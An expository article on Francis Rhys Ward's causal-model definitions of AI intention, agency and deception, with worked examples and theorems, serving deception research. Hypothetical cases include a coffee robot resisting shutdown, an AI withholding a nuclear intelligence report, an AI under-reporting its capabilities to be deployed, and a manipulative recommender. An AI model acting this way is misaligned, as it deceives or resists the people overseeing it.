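# Francis Rhys Ward's causal definitions of AI deception, intention and agency

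## Ward's question and the causal models he uses

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to intentionally make them believe something false, so the target needs a belief and the deceiver needs an intention. This makes it hard for researchers to call an AI system deceptive, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems believe or intend anything. Francis Rhys Ward, an AI safety researcher who took his doctorate at Imperial College London, has worked with colleagues on a way to avoid this disagreement. He defines belief and intention by what a system would do if its circumstances changed, and he writes the definitions in the mathematics of cause and effect.

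Other researchers have mostly dealt with this by hedging, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples. Micah Carroll and his co-authors, writing about manipulation, describe a system that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", but Ward's team finds the exact meaning of this phrase unclear. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and his co-authors, who study lying by language models, leave the intention to deceive out of their definition of lying because they think nobody has clearly defined intention for such models. Murray Shanahan warns against applying words like "believes" and "knows" to AI systems too readily. Ward would rather keep the ordinary words and define them in a way that an experimenter can check.

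Philosophers still disagree about whether apparent deception by language models is genuine deception, according to *AI deception*, a paper from Ruhr University Bochum. But people who disagree about machine minds can still agree on how a system would behave if someone changed its surroundings, and that may be enough for safety testing.

### Ward and his papers

Ward studied mathematics at Cardiff and artificial intelligence at Imperial before starting his PhD on AI deception. According to his doctoral centre's profile, Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, he also held a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he studied the incentives that AI agents may have to manipulate humans and one another. During his PhD, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked him why he cared about the subject. He said, in the Future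 of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward*, that he considered himself an effective altruist and a longtermist, and that he thought the future of humanity was incredibly valuable and AI was probably the most important influence on how it goes.

He is now research director of Arrow Research, a new AI safety non-profit in London. His profile from MATS, an AI safety research programme, lists his current interests as alignment science and technical governance. His interest in alignment science includes work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw so they can study it. He describes technical governance as research that reduces public uncertainty about important questions.

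Many of Ward's technical tools come from the Causal Incentives Working Group, which, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded in late 2020. Ward was a member by 2023. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, which he wrote with Everitt, Hammond and others, sets out the group's view that the words used to describe agency are already causal. On this view, a system has a goal when the goal drives its behaviour, and asking what someone intended means asking what caused them to act. The introduction contrasts a misaligned AI agent with an asteroid heading for Earth, which may kill everyone but does not intend to and will not resist being redirected.

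Ward's definitions changed over several papers. In a 2022 workshop paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli defined an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. In a second workshop paper that year, *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward moved to structural causal games as the modelling framework. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) then reintroduced belief and intention, defining both in terms of behaviour, in a three-page extended abstract called *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. A longer treatment, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. The Causal Incentives Working Group summarises it as a formal definition of intent and deception with illustrative experiments. The 2024 paper deals only with intention, and in *Towards a Theory of AI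 Personhood*, Ward (2025) asks when an AI system might count as a person.

### One agent: Alice waters her plants

The 2024 paper introduces intention with an example in which Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. With a few invented numbers, this example can illustrate most of the formal framework. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and the plants grow on any day when they get water, from rain or from Alice. She gains 10 points on each day the plants grow and loses 1 point for the effort each time she waters them.

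A causal graph of this story has four variables. Rain and growth are *chance variables*, parts of the world that nobody in the model chooses. Watering is a *decision variable*. Alice's score is a *utility variable*, the quantity she wants to be high. Arrows run from each cause to whatever it directly affects, so there are arrows from rain and watering to growth, and from growth and watering to the score. If Alice looks out of the window before deciding, another arrow, called an *observation link*, runs from rain to watering to show what she knows when she acts.

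The graph becomes a *structural causal influence model* with two additions. Every variable except the decision gets a function that determines its value from the variables pointing to it. The random factors outside the graph, which are the model's only source of chance, get a probability distribution. A *setting* gives a value to each of these outside factors. Only the weather is random here, so there are two settings, wet and dry.

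Alice's *policy* is her rule for choosing what to do based on what she observes. A policy and a setting together determine everything that happens. If she waters only when it is dry, then in the dry setting she waters, the plants grow and she scores 9. The *expected utility* of a policy is its average score, with each setting weighted by its probability. For watering only when dry, this is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3. The first column of figures below gives the expected utility of each of her four possible policies.

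| Policy | As things stand | Growth guaranteed | Alice's water has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 3.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Always water | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Water only when dry | 9.3 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Water only when raining | 2.7 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

Without the observation link, Alice could choose only between the first two rows and would score at most 9, which is 0.3 points less than she can get by looking out of the window.

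The other two columns show *interventions*. An intervention is a change from outside the model that replaces the function for one or more variables. If a neighbour installs irrigation that makes the plants grow whatever happens, the intervention fixes growth at "yes". If something in the tap water stops it from helping the plants, the intervention makes growth depend on rain alone. In both cases, Alice's best policy becomes never to water. The irrigation case illustrates the idea behind Ward's definition of intention. We can tell that Alice waters in order to make the plants grow because she would have no reason to water if they were going to grow anyway.

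That test works only if Alice knows about the irrigation. Otherwise she keeps watering on dry days and scores 9.3 instead of the 10 she could have had. Researchers in this area call a change a *pre-policy* intervention if the agent can take it into account, and a *post-policy* intervention if it comes too late for the agent to adapt. An experimenter learns little about a system's reasons from a post-policy intervention.

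A record of which days Alice watered and which days the plants grew could not replace the graph. *Causality*, a post Ward co-wrote with Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, explains why using the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. Turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today. Statistics alone show only that the two go together, so they can't be used to work out what intervening on either would do.

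A causal model can describe the world as it is or as Alice believes it to be. If her plants are plastic and she has not noticed, only the model of her beliefs has an arrow from watering to growth. Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model when they define intention in terms of what the agent believes and wants, and the model of the actual world when they try to infer intention from behaviour.

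### Two agents

Deception takes at least two parties, so Ward needed a causal model with several decision-makers. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, which combines the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models with game theory. In a *structural causal game*, each agent has its own decisions and utilities, and everything else works as in the single-agent model.

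Suppose Alice and Ben share a flowerbed. Each gains 10 points if it grows, anyone who waters it loses 1 point, and both must decide whether to water before they know the weather. If Alice waters and Ben does not, she scores 9 and he scores 10. Alice would average 3 if she stopped, and Ben would drop to 9 if he started, so neither has a reason to change. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

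It is also an equilibrium for Ben to water and Alice not to, which complicates causal questions. For example, whether paying for Alice's watering can would make her better off depends on which of them waters. Hammond and colleagues therefore allow questions about what holds in every equilibrium of a game. They also have to account for agents responding to each other, since a change that affects only Alice's costs may alter what Ben does.

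Observation links between agents make deception possible. In the *Causality* post, a gardener sometimes sows new grass, and birds like to eat the seed. The birds can't see the seed from a distance, but they can see whether the sprinkler is on, which is more likely when the grass is new. The gardener wants to water the new grass without alerting the birds to it. His watering affects the birds' decision as well as the lawn, so he has a reason to care what they conclude from it.

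### What counts as an agent

So far the person drawing the graph has decided who the agents are, and mathematically they could give a decision variable even to a rock. Ward takes his answer from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water very well, but only by accident, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. Alice also passes the test, because she would stop watering if she learned that her water did nothing.

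Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Three times in four it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 for choosing left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it switches to choosing left. To show this in a causal diagram, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node for the rule that governs it. An arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule shows that the mouse adapts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and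 which are the goals behind them.

A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would behave the same way if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, however, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed. The answer therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which may seem odd. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

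Under a rival definition from Laurent Orseau and co-authors, something is an agent if a short description of its goal is enough to summarise its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, and so risks counting the rock as an agent. The objection seems right, and it applies to any definition that leaves out what would have happened otherwise.

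In another post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (including Ward) prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, ranking a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They include the thermostat because they also consider factors other than adaptation, such as how many options a system has and how much its choices affect.

### Why not a logic of belief, desire and intention

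Computer scientists already had a theory of artificial intention when Ward began. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, trace it to 1987, when the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a theory that combined belief, desire and intention. Programmers have since used this theory to build agents that store their beliefs and desires explicitly and select intentions that, given their beliefs, should satisfy their desires. Logicians have written formal systems for reasoning about such agents.

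Ward and colleagues give two reasons for not using these frameworks. First, the frameworks usually take intention as a primitive, a notion that the theory starts from without defining. This is harmless when a programmer has written the intentions into the software and can look them up, but it does not help someone find out whether a trained neural network has any intentions. Second, the frameworks do not combine easily with statistical learning, which developers use to build the systems that Ward wants to assess. Causal influence models can represent a learning system and its environment, and they let researchers derive intention from the model.

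Causal models do require somebody to choose the variables. A commenter on the *Causality* post gave the example of a sprinkler whose sensor turns it on only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The commenter puts down a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, and the grass dies. Someone replied in the post's defence that the person and the sensor measure colour differently, so they are using different variables. Once everyone agrees on how to measure and set each variable, the causal relations are objective, and ordinary language has the same difficulty. That is a fair defence of causal models in general, but it helps less when testing an AI system, because the tester cannot simply ask the system which variables it uses. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a system's intentions from its behaviour assumes that the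 observer and the system share a model of the environment.

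## A recommender system and the definition of intention

The irrigation example showed that Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow. Ward and colleagues turn this test into a definition of *intentionally causing* an outcome, which means bringing about something that was a reason for choosing the policy. They build the definition in three steps, each handling an example that the previous version gets wrong. Then they apply it to a recommender system that can keep people watching by showing them either what they like or something addictive.

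### Three versions of the definition

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. In the first version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good as the chosen one, provided it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start a fire, so he intends to collect the money. But if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn the garage, so he foresees the loss of the car without intending it.

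The test also works when an agent tries to affect something and fails. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and the patient dies. Guaranteeing the patient's death without surgery does not make withholding surgery more attractive, so the robot did not intend the death. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended the patient's survival.

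The first version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 points to her and the donation costs her 7, so that donating is worth 5 overall. If she could get the tax deduction without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. The same is true of the other two benefits, so the first version implies that she intends none of them.

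In the second version, an outcome counts if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test together, provided that no smaller set within it also passes. Any two of Alice's benefits pass, because having two for free is worth 8. Each benefit belongs to at least one such pair, so she intends each of them. The newsletter drops out, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it. (Strictly, she does not intend all three benefits at once, since two are always enough. This oddity seems harmless.)

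This step comes from an earlier definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, in their 2018 paper *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In the paper, a man plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would plant it even if either of them were going to die anyway, so neither death passes the test alone, though he plainly intends both.

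The third version takes account of luck. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals that lead submarines into minefields, which lie to the east in some settings and to the west in others. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy gets the desired result but has not caused it. Ward and colleagues therefore ask in which settings the outcome would have to be guaranteed, and again include no more settings than necessary. Guaranteeing the outcome where it would have happened anyway makes no difference, so the spy intends only the sinkings that the signals cause.

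### Definition 6

The formal version, Definition 6 in the 2024 paper, applies to whole policies. Call the agent's actual policy π, and let π̂ be a *reference policy*, an alternative that the agent could have followed. Choose a set of variables Y and, for each of them, some settings, which together make up W. Then imagine that the agent follows π̂, but that in the chosen settings an outside intervention gives each chosen variable the value it would have had under π. Ward and colleagues call this a *contextual intervention*, because it operates only in some settings. The main condition is

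EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y set to its values under π in the settings W),

where EU is expected utility. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if some choice of Y and W that includes them meets this condition for some reference policy, and no smaller choice would do.

The left side is what the agent expects to get from its policy π. The right side is what it would expect to get from the alternative π̂ if the chosen outcomes happened anyway. When the right side is at least as large, the agent would gain nothing more by keeping to π, so those outcomes were its reasons for preferring π to π̂.

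Definition 6 uses the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

### The recommender in numbers

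Ward and colleagues adapt their recommender from an example by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the system has data on past behaviour that reveals which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user always watches addictive content, but watches comedy or drama only if they prefer it. The system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It therefore has two optimal policies, a helpful one that matches the user's preference and a manipulative one that always shows addictive content.

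Suppose the recommender follows the manipulative policy. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, but the example is small enough to calculate by hand.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the preference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, but drama fans watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

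With "always comedy" as the reference policy, the shortfall is 0.5, and making the user watch in the drama setting alone closes the gap. The system therefore intentionally causes drama fans to watch, but not comedy fans, since they would have watched the comedy anyway. If the reference policy is "always drama", the system intentionally causes only comedy fans to watch.

If the reference policy is the helpful one, it scores the same as the manipulative policy. The condition then holds with nothing fixed, so the smallest set is empty and the system intends nothing. This follows because the system has no reason to prefer addiction, though it may seem strange, since most people would want to compare the manipulative policy with the helpful one. The definition can explain why the system shows addictive content rather than only comedy, but not why it shows addictive content rather than what the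 user likes.

So whether an outcome counts as intended depends on the reference policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defended this feature of their own definition with the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. This seems reasonable, because we often take part of a situation for granted when we ask why someone did something.

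The reference set still has to be chosen carefully, because Definition 6 requires only that *some* policy in it meets the condition. Adding policies can therefore create intentions but not remove them. If Alice's alternatives include burning down her house, then under the definition she waters her plants partly with the intention of keeping the house standing. Ward and colleagues say that the reference set should contain the relevant choices available to the agent, but they give no rule for deciding which are relevant.

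### Intention and causation

By Theorem 7, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. In the simplest case, the outcome would not have happened if the agent had decided otherwise. The theorem holds because the definition of intention requires fixing as little as possible. If the reference policy would have produced the same outcome in the same setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so that setting could be left out.

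Ward and colleagues infer that an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would be the same under every policy. This holds in simple cases, but not in general. Suppose a burglar can either stay at home or cut an alarm wire and break in. He gains 1 point from the loot and loses 2 if the alarm rings. The alarm stays silent whichever he chooses. Now suppose he stays at home, but we fix some outcomes as they would be in the burglary. If we fix only the break-in, the wire is uncut, so the alarm rings and he gets −1. If we fix only the silence, he gets 0. We have to fix both to match the 1 point he gets from the burglary, so under Definition 6 he intentionally causes the silence. That seems correct, since he cut the wire to keep the alarm silent. Theorem 7 still holds, because Halpern's full definition of an actual cause allows us to hold the break-in fixed while asking what would have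 happened if the wire were intact.

The paper's main criticism of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner is also based on the link to causation. They first define *intending to affect* a variable, the idea that Definition 6 refines. They then define *intending to bring about* a particular value of the variable, which requires the agent to intend to affect the variable, consider the value possible, and expect no other possible value to be better.

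Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which scores higher than ordinary viewing. The recommender has no influence over this, but because it is the best possible outcome, the recommender intends it under the 2018 definition. Ordinary viewing, which the recommender works to produce, is only second best and so does not count as intended. Definition 6 gives the opposite result in both cases. This is a good objection to the 2018 definition, though the part about ordinary viewing depends on sleep scoring strictly higher. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed some of the difficulty, remarking that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize rather than intends to, and might be happy with a smaller one.

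They included the best-value condition because, without it, a surgeon who intends to affect whether a patient lives might count as intending the patient's death. Definition 6 avoids this by using settings. Fixing the death in the settings where surgery fails doesn't make the alternative more attractive, so the definition excludes those settings.

### Means, ends and paths in the graph

Two further theorems connect intention to the structure of the causal graph. By Theorem 10, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a path of arrows from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, every policy gives the same outcome. If no path leads from the outcome to the utility, fixing the outcome cannot change the agent's utility. In both cases, the outcome is not in the smallest set.

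Ward and colleagues also prove that, for any graph with such a path, some model with that graph has an agent that intentionally causes the outcome (Theorem 11). They construct this model by making each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility depends entirely on the outcome and the outcome depends entirely on the decision. A graph alone can therefore be enough to rule out an intention, but not to establish that an agent has one.

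Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *Agent Incentives* that the same path condition applies to what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, choosing its influence on that variable separately from its other effects on the world would affect its utility. Intention is not equivalent to this incentive, because it concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually follows, but the two ideas apply to the same graphs.

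In the recommender that Everitt and colleagues describe, the posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps because a more emotional user is easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. The user's opinions then no longer lie on a path to the reward, so by Theorem 10 the system cannot intend to change them, though it might still do so as a side effect. The fix requires a model that predicts what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them.

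Instrumental goals matter in AI safety because a system with a harmless final goal may use harmful means to reach it. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It would skip acquiring beans if it already had them, and it would not resist if nobody could switch it off. It therefore intends each of these steps, including the resistance to shutdown, although its only final goal is to deliver the coffee.

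Definition 6 handles means well, but it can fail to count an end as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who values good grades at 10 points and a job at 10, and who loses 1 point by studying. Studying will get her good grades, which will get her the job, so studying is worth 19. If she were guaranteed the job but not the grades, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too, so not studying would be worth 20 and she would stop. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, and by this definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the right answer by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Definition 6 keeps their smallest-set condition, so it needs the same repair, and whether it counts an outcome as intended can depend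 a good deal on the choice of variables.

### Ashton's legal requirements

Lawyers have their own reasons for wanting a definition of intention. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of inner mental states, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, used criminal law, mainly from England and the United States, to set out what a definition for algorithms should satisfy. Ward and colleagues test Definition 6 against seven of Ashton's requirements.

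| Requirement | Definition 6 |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Met, by Theorem 7 |
| The result need not be likely | Met, since any probability above zero is enough |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view | Met, since the model is the agent's |
| Intent does not depend on success | Met, with a qualification |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Met |
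| Near-certain side-effects can be indirectly intended | Not met |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Met, since the agent chooses a whole policy |

The qualification about success arises because Definition 6 assigns intentions in particular settings. An assassin who fires from a great distance and misses has not intentionally caused a death in the setting that occurred. Legally, this would still be attempted murder. To reach the same conclusion using Definition 6, we have to ask whether the assassin intentionally causes a death in any setting they considered possible.

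The missing requirement is more serious. Lawyers distinguish *direct intent*, which covers what someone aims at, from *indirect* or *oblique intent*, which covers side-effects the person knows are virtually certain. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber has no wish to kill the passengers, but English law can treat this as murder. Under Definition 6, the passengers are in the same position as Alice's car, so the bomber does not intend their deaths. Ward and colleagues accept this because they set out to capture only direct intent.

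Ashton thinks that algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm as a side-effect than by aiming at it. If so, a court that used Definition 6 alone would miss most of the cases that matter. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), says that an agent that directly intends something also obliquely intends any side-effect whose probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the success of the plan. The second option matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Ashton developed this rule for two earlier definitions, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but it doesn't refer to utility and looks easy to add to Definition 6. The rule is broad, though. As Ashton notes, it implies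 that a bomber who would otherwise have gone shopping obliquely intends not to go shopping.

The requirement that foresight be the agent's own raises a different problem, because some systems may not foresee anything. A *model-free* reinforcement learner learns which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition on which someone who acts with intent must believe that the act might bring about the result, and raises the worry that saying such a learner believes this stretches the meaning of "believe" too far. The same worry applies to Definition 6, which starts from the agent's causal model. One response is to infer intention from behaviour, as Ward and colleagues do with a second definition. Another is to look at the designers. *Ethical Implications of Training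 Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's idea of intent to the design of an algorithm, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

Definition 6 also covers only models with a single decision, though choosing a policy for a long task can count as one decision. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, takes another approach to agents that act over many steps. He measures intention by degree, with an "intention quotient", and uses it to judge from a system's past behaviour whether it caused a harm intentionally.

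## A signalling game and the definition of deception

Ward bases his definition of deception on that of the philosopher Thomas Carson, who says that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you do not hold yourself. The last condition is needed because people often pass on mistakes in good faith. Ward's other main source is James Mahon's survey of the philosophical literature.

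In their 2023 extended abstract, Ward and colleagues turn this into three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition φ if:

1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the signaller does not believe φ.

(The abstract has "intends to bring about" in the first condition. The wording here comes from Ward's later work and matches Definition 6.)

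### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means acting as though you know it is true. If a walker is 90% sure that the ice will hold and crosses it, she accepts that it will hold. Ward and colleagues define belief as acceptance, because agents that want to influence each other mainly care about what the others will do.

The test for belief uses a second version of the game with an extra observation link, which lets the agent see whether φ is true. The agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The walker meets both conditions. Someone who would cross even knowing the ice wouldn't hold fails the second, so we can't tell from the crossing what they think about the ice.

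It follows that no agent can believe both φ and its opposite, since that would mean acting in two different ways at once. The test doesn't measure degrees of belief, so a walker who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure count as having the same belief if they both cross. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

### The war game

The main example adapts a standard signalling game from economics. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type, but the target does not. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

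In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Since the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, the target learns nothing from seeing a defence. The target still believes the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, so it scores 0.9 on average by holding off and would score 0.1 by attacking. The signaller's scores, calculated from the payoffs, are as follows.

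| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (retreat when weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, and the target never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Honesty, the reference policy, scores 0.1 less than always defending, because a weak signaller that retreats provokes an attack. If the target were never going to attack, honesty would be the better policy, so the signaller always defends to prevent attacks. Under Definition 6, we need to rule out the attack only when the signaller is weak, since a strong signaller is safe under either policy. The signaller, when weak, therefore intentionally causes the target not to attack, and the first condition holds.

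If the target could see the signaller's type, it would attack only weak signallers. In fact it never attacks, which is how it would act if it knew the signaller was strong, but not if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore believes the signaller is strong, which is false one time in ten. The signaller defends whatever its type, so it fails the second part of the belief test and does not believe that it is strong. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception hold.

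The bluff lowers the target's average score by 0.1, because the target would score 1 every time against an honest signaller. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' proof, in a 2022 workshop paper, that truthfulness is always best for the target if the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's own decision.

This is a slightly odd case of deception, because the signaller has prevented the target from learning the truth rather than persuaded it of something false. The target still has its initial 90% confidence, which is accurate. It counts as having a false belief only because it acts as though it were certain.

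### Honest mistakes and garbled messages

If a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy wrongly calls it in, his call does not count as deception under this definition. He intentionally gives the player a false belief, but he believes it too, so the third condition fails.

In the other example, a submarine sends the location of a minefield to a second submarine, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief about the location. The sender knows the true location, so only the first condition can rule this out as deception. Ward and colleagues explain that the sender intends to influence the receiver's decision but not to cause a false belief. This doesn't quite fit their definition, since the first condition doesn't mention belief. A better explanation is that the sender does not intend the receiver's *mistaken* decision. Guaranteeing that decision would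 not make any other policy more attractive to a sender that wants the receiver to avoid the mines.

### Two difficulties

The signaller in the war game can see its own type, but on Ward's test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, because it would defend in either case. The definition still gives the right answer, since the third condition requires only that the signaller not believe φ. The condition therefore treats someone who knows that φ is false the same as someone who is ignorant or indifferent.

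Suppose an estate agent tells every buyer that the roof is sound, because this helps sales. She sincerely but wrongly thinks that one particular roof is sound. She would have said the same whatever she thought, so on Ward's test she does not believe the roof is sound and she deceives the buyer, though on Carson's definition she does not deceive him. One could defend Ward's answer by arguing that she was reckless, but it relies on a different concept of deception.

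An example from the 2022 paper raises the same problem. An AI system in a nuclear command centre can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. Its goal is to avoid a launch, and the human in charge will launch only if an enemy attack seems likely. If attacks are rare, the human will not launch without the report, so the system withholds it. Ward and colleagues suggested that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case, because the system does not know what it is concealing. But the 2023 conditions appear to include it. When the report would have warned of an attack, the system has intentionally prevented a launch, the human falsely believes that no attack is coming, and the system has no belief about whether one is.

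Looking at more than one decision might help. If a weak signaller defends the front but also moves its supplies to the rear, the second decision shows that it does not accept that it is strong.

The other difficulty is that Carson requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, whereas Ward's first condition is only about the target's decision. Structural causal games have no variables for beliefs, so the decision is the closest thing to a belief that a signaller can intend to cause. But suppose a shop cuts the price of a polyester jacket to sell it. Alice buys it, having wrongly assumed that it is wool, and would not have bought it had she known it was polyester. The shop intended the sale, and Alice has a false belief that the shop does not share, so all three conditions hold even though the shop did nothing to cause her mistake.

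The 2022 definition would exclude this case because it counted influence as signalling only if the signaller would have no incentive to influence a target who could see the truth. A price cut would still attract customers who had read the label, so the shop is not signalling anything about wool. But a weak signaller in the war game could not influence a target that already knew its type. Adding a similar condition to the 2023 definition would probably fix the problem.

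### When the agents have different models of the game

So far both agents have shared one correct model of the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each agent its own model of the game, together with beliefs about the other agents' models, beliefs about those agents' beliefs, and so on.

In an example from Ward and his co-authors, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can already see what the capabilities are. The system wrongly thinks that the human cannot see them and will refuse to deploy it if they are high. It wants to be deployed, so it always reports low capabilities. When they are high, the human notices the false report and refuses to deploy the system.

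Foxabbott and colleagues do not apply the definition of deception to this case, but it is easy to do. The human knows the truth, so the system has not deceived anyone, but all three conditions hold in the system's own model of the game. This suggests a way to define *attempted* deception, which Ward's definition leaves out and a safety tester would want to know about.

The new framework therefore eases the assumption of a shared model, though someone still has to write down what each agent believes. It also needs a replacement for Nash equilibrium. Because the human is certain that the system's model is wrong, a Nash equilibrium doesn't limit how the human would act if that model were right. The system may then have to expect random behaviour from someone it considers rational. Foxabbott and colleagues instead assume that each chain of beliefs about beliefs is finite, and work out the agents'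 best responses from the end of the chain back to the start.

### Training agents not to deceive

In a small game, a program can check Ward's conditions. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund used such a check to train signallers that do not deceive, and compared this method with a simpler one that prevents the signaller from influencing the target at all.

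The simpler method, *path-specific objectives*, trains the signaller in a version of the game without the arrow from its decision to the target's decision, so it cannot gain by influencing the target. In the war game, the only reward it can still affect is the point for doing what suits its type, so it learns to retreat when weak.

In the second game, only the signaller can see a number (0, 1 or 2). It names a number, and the target then bets on what the real one is. The signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). The signaller's best policy is to lie then and tell the truth otherwise. The target should still trust it, since trusting makes the target right 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. When training removes the signaller's influence, nothing the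 signaller does affects its score, so it learns nothing. As Sahbane and colleagues point out, the method prevents teaching, persuasion and coordination as well as deception.

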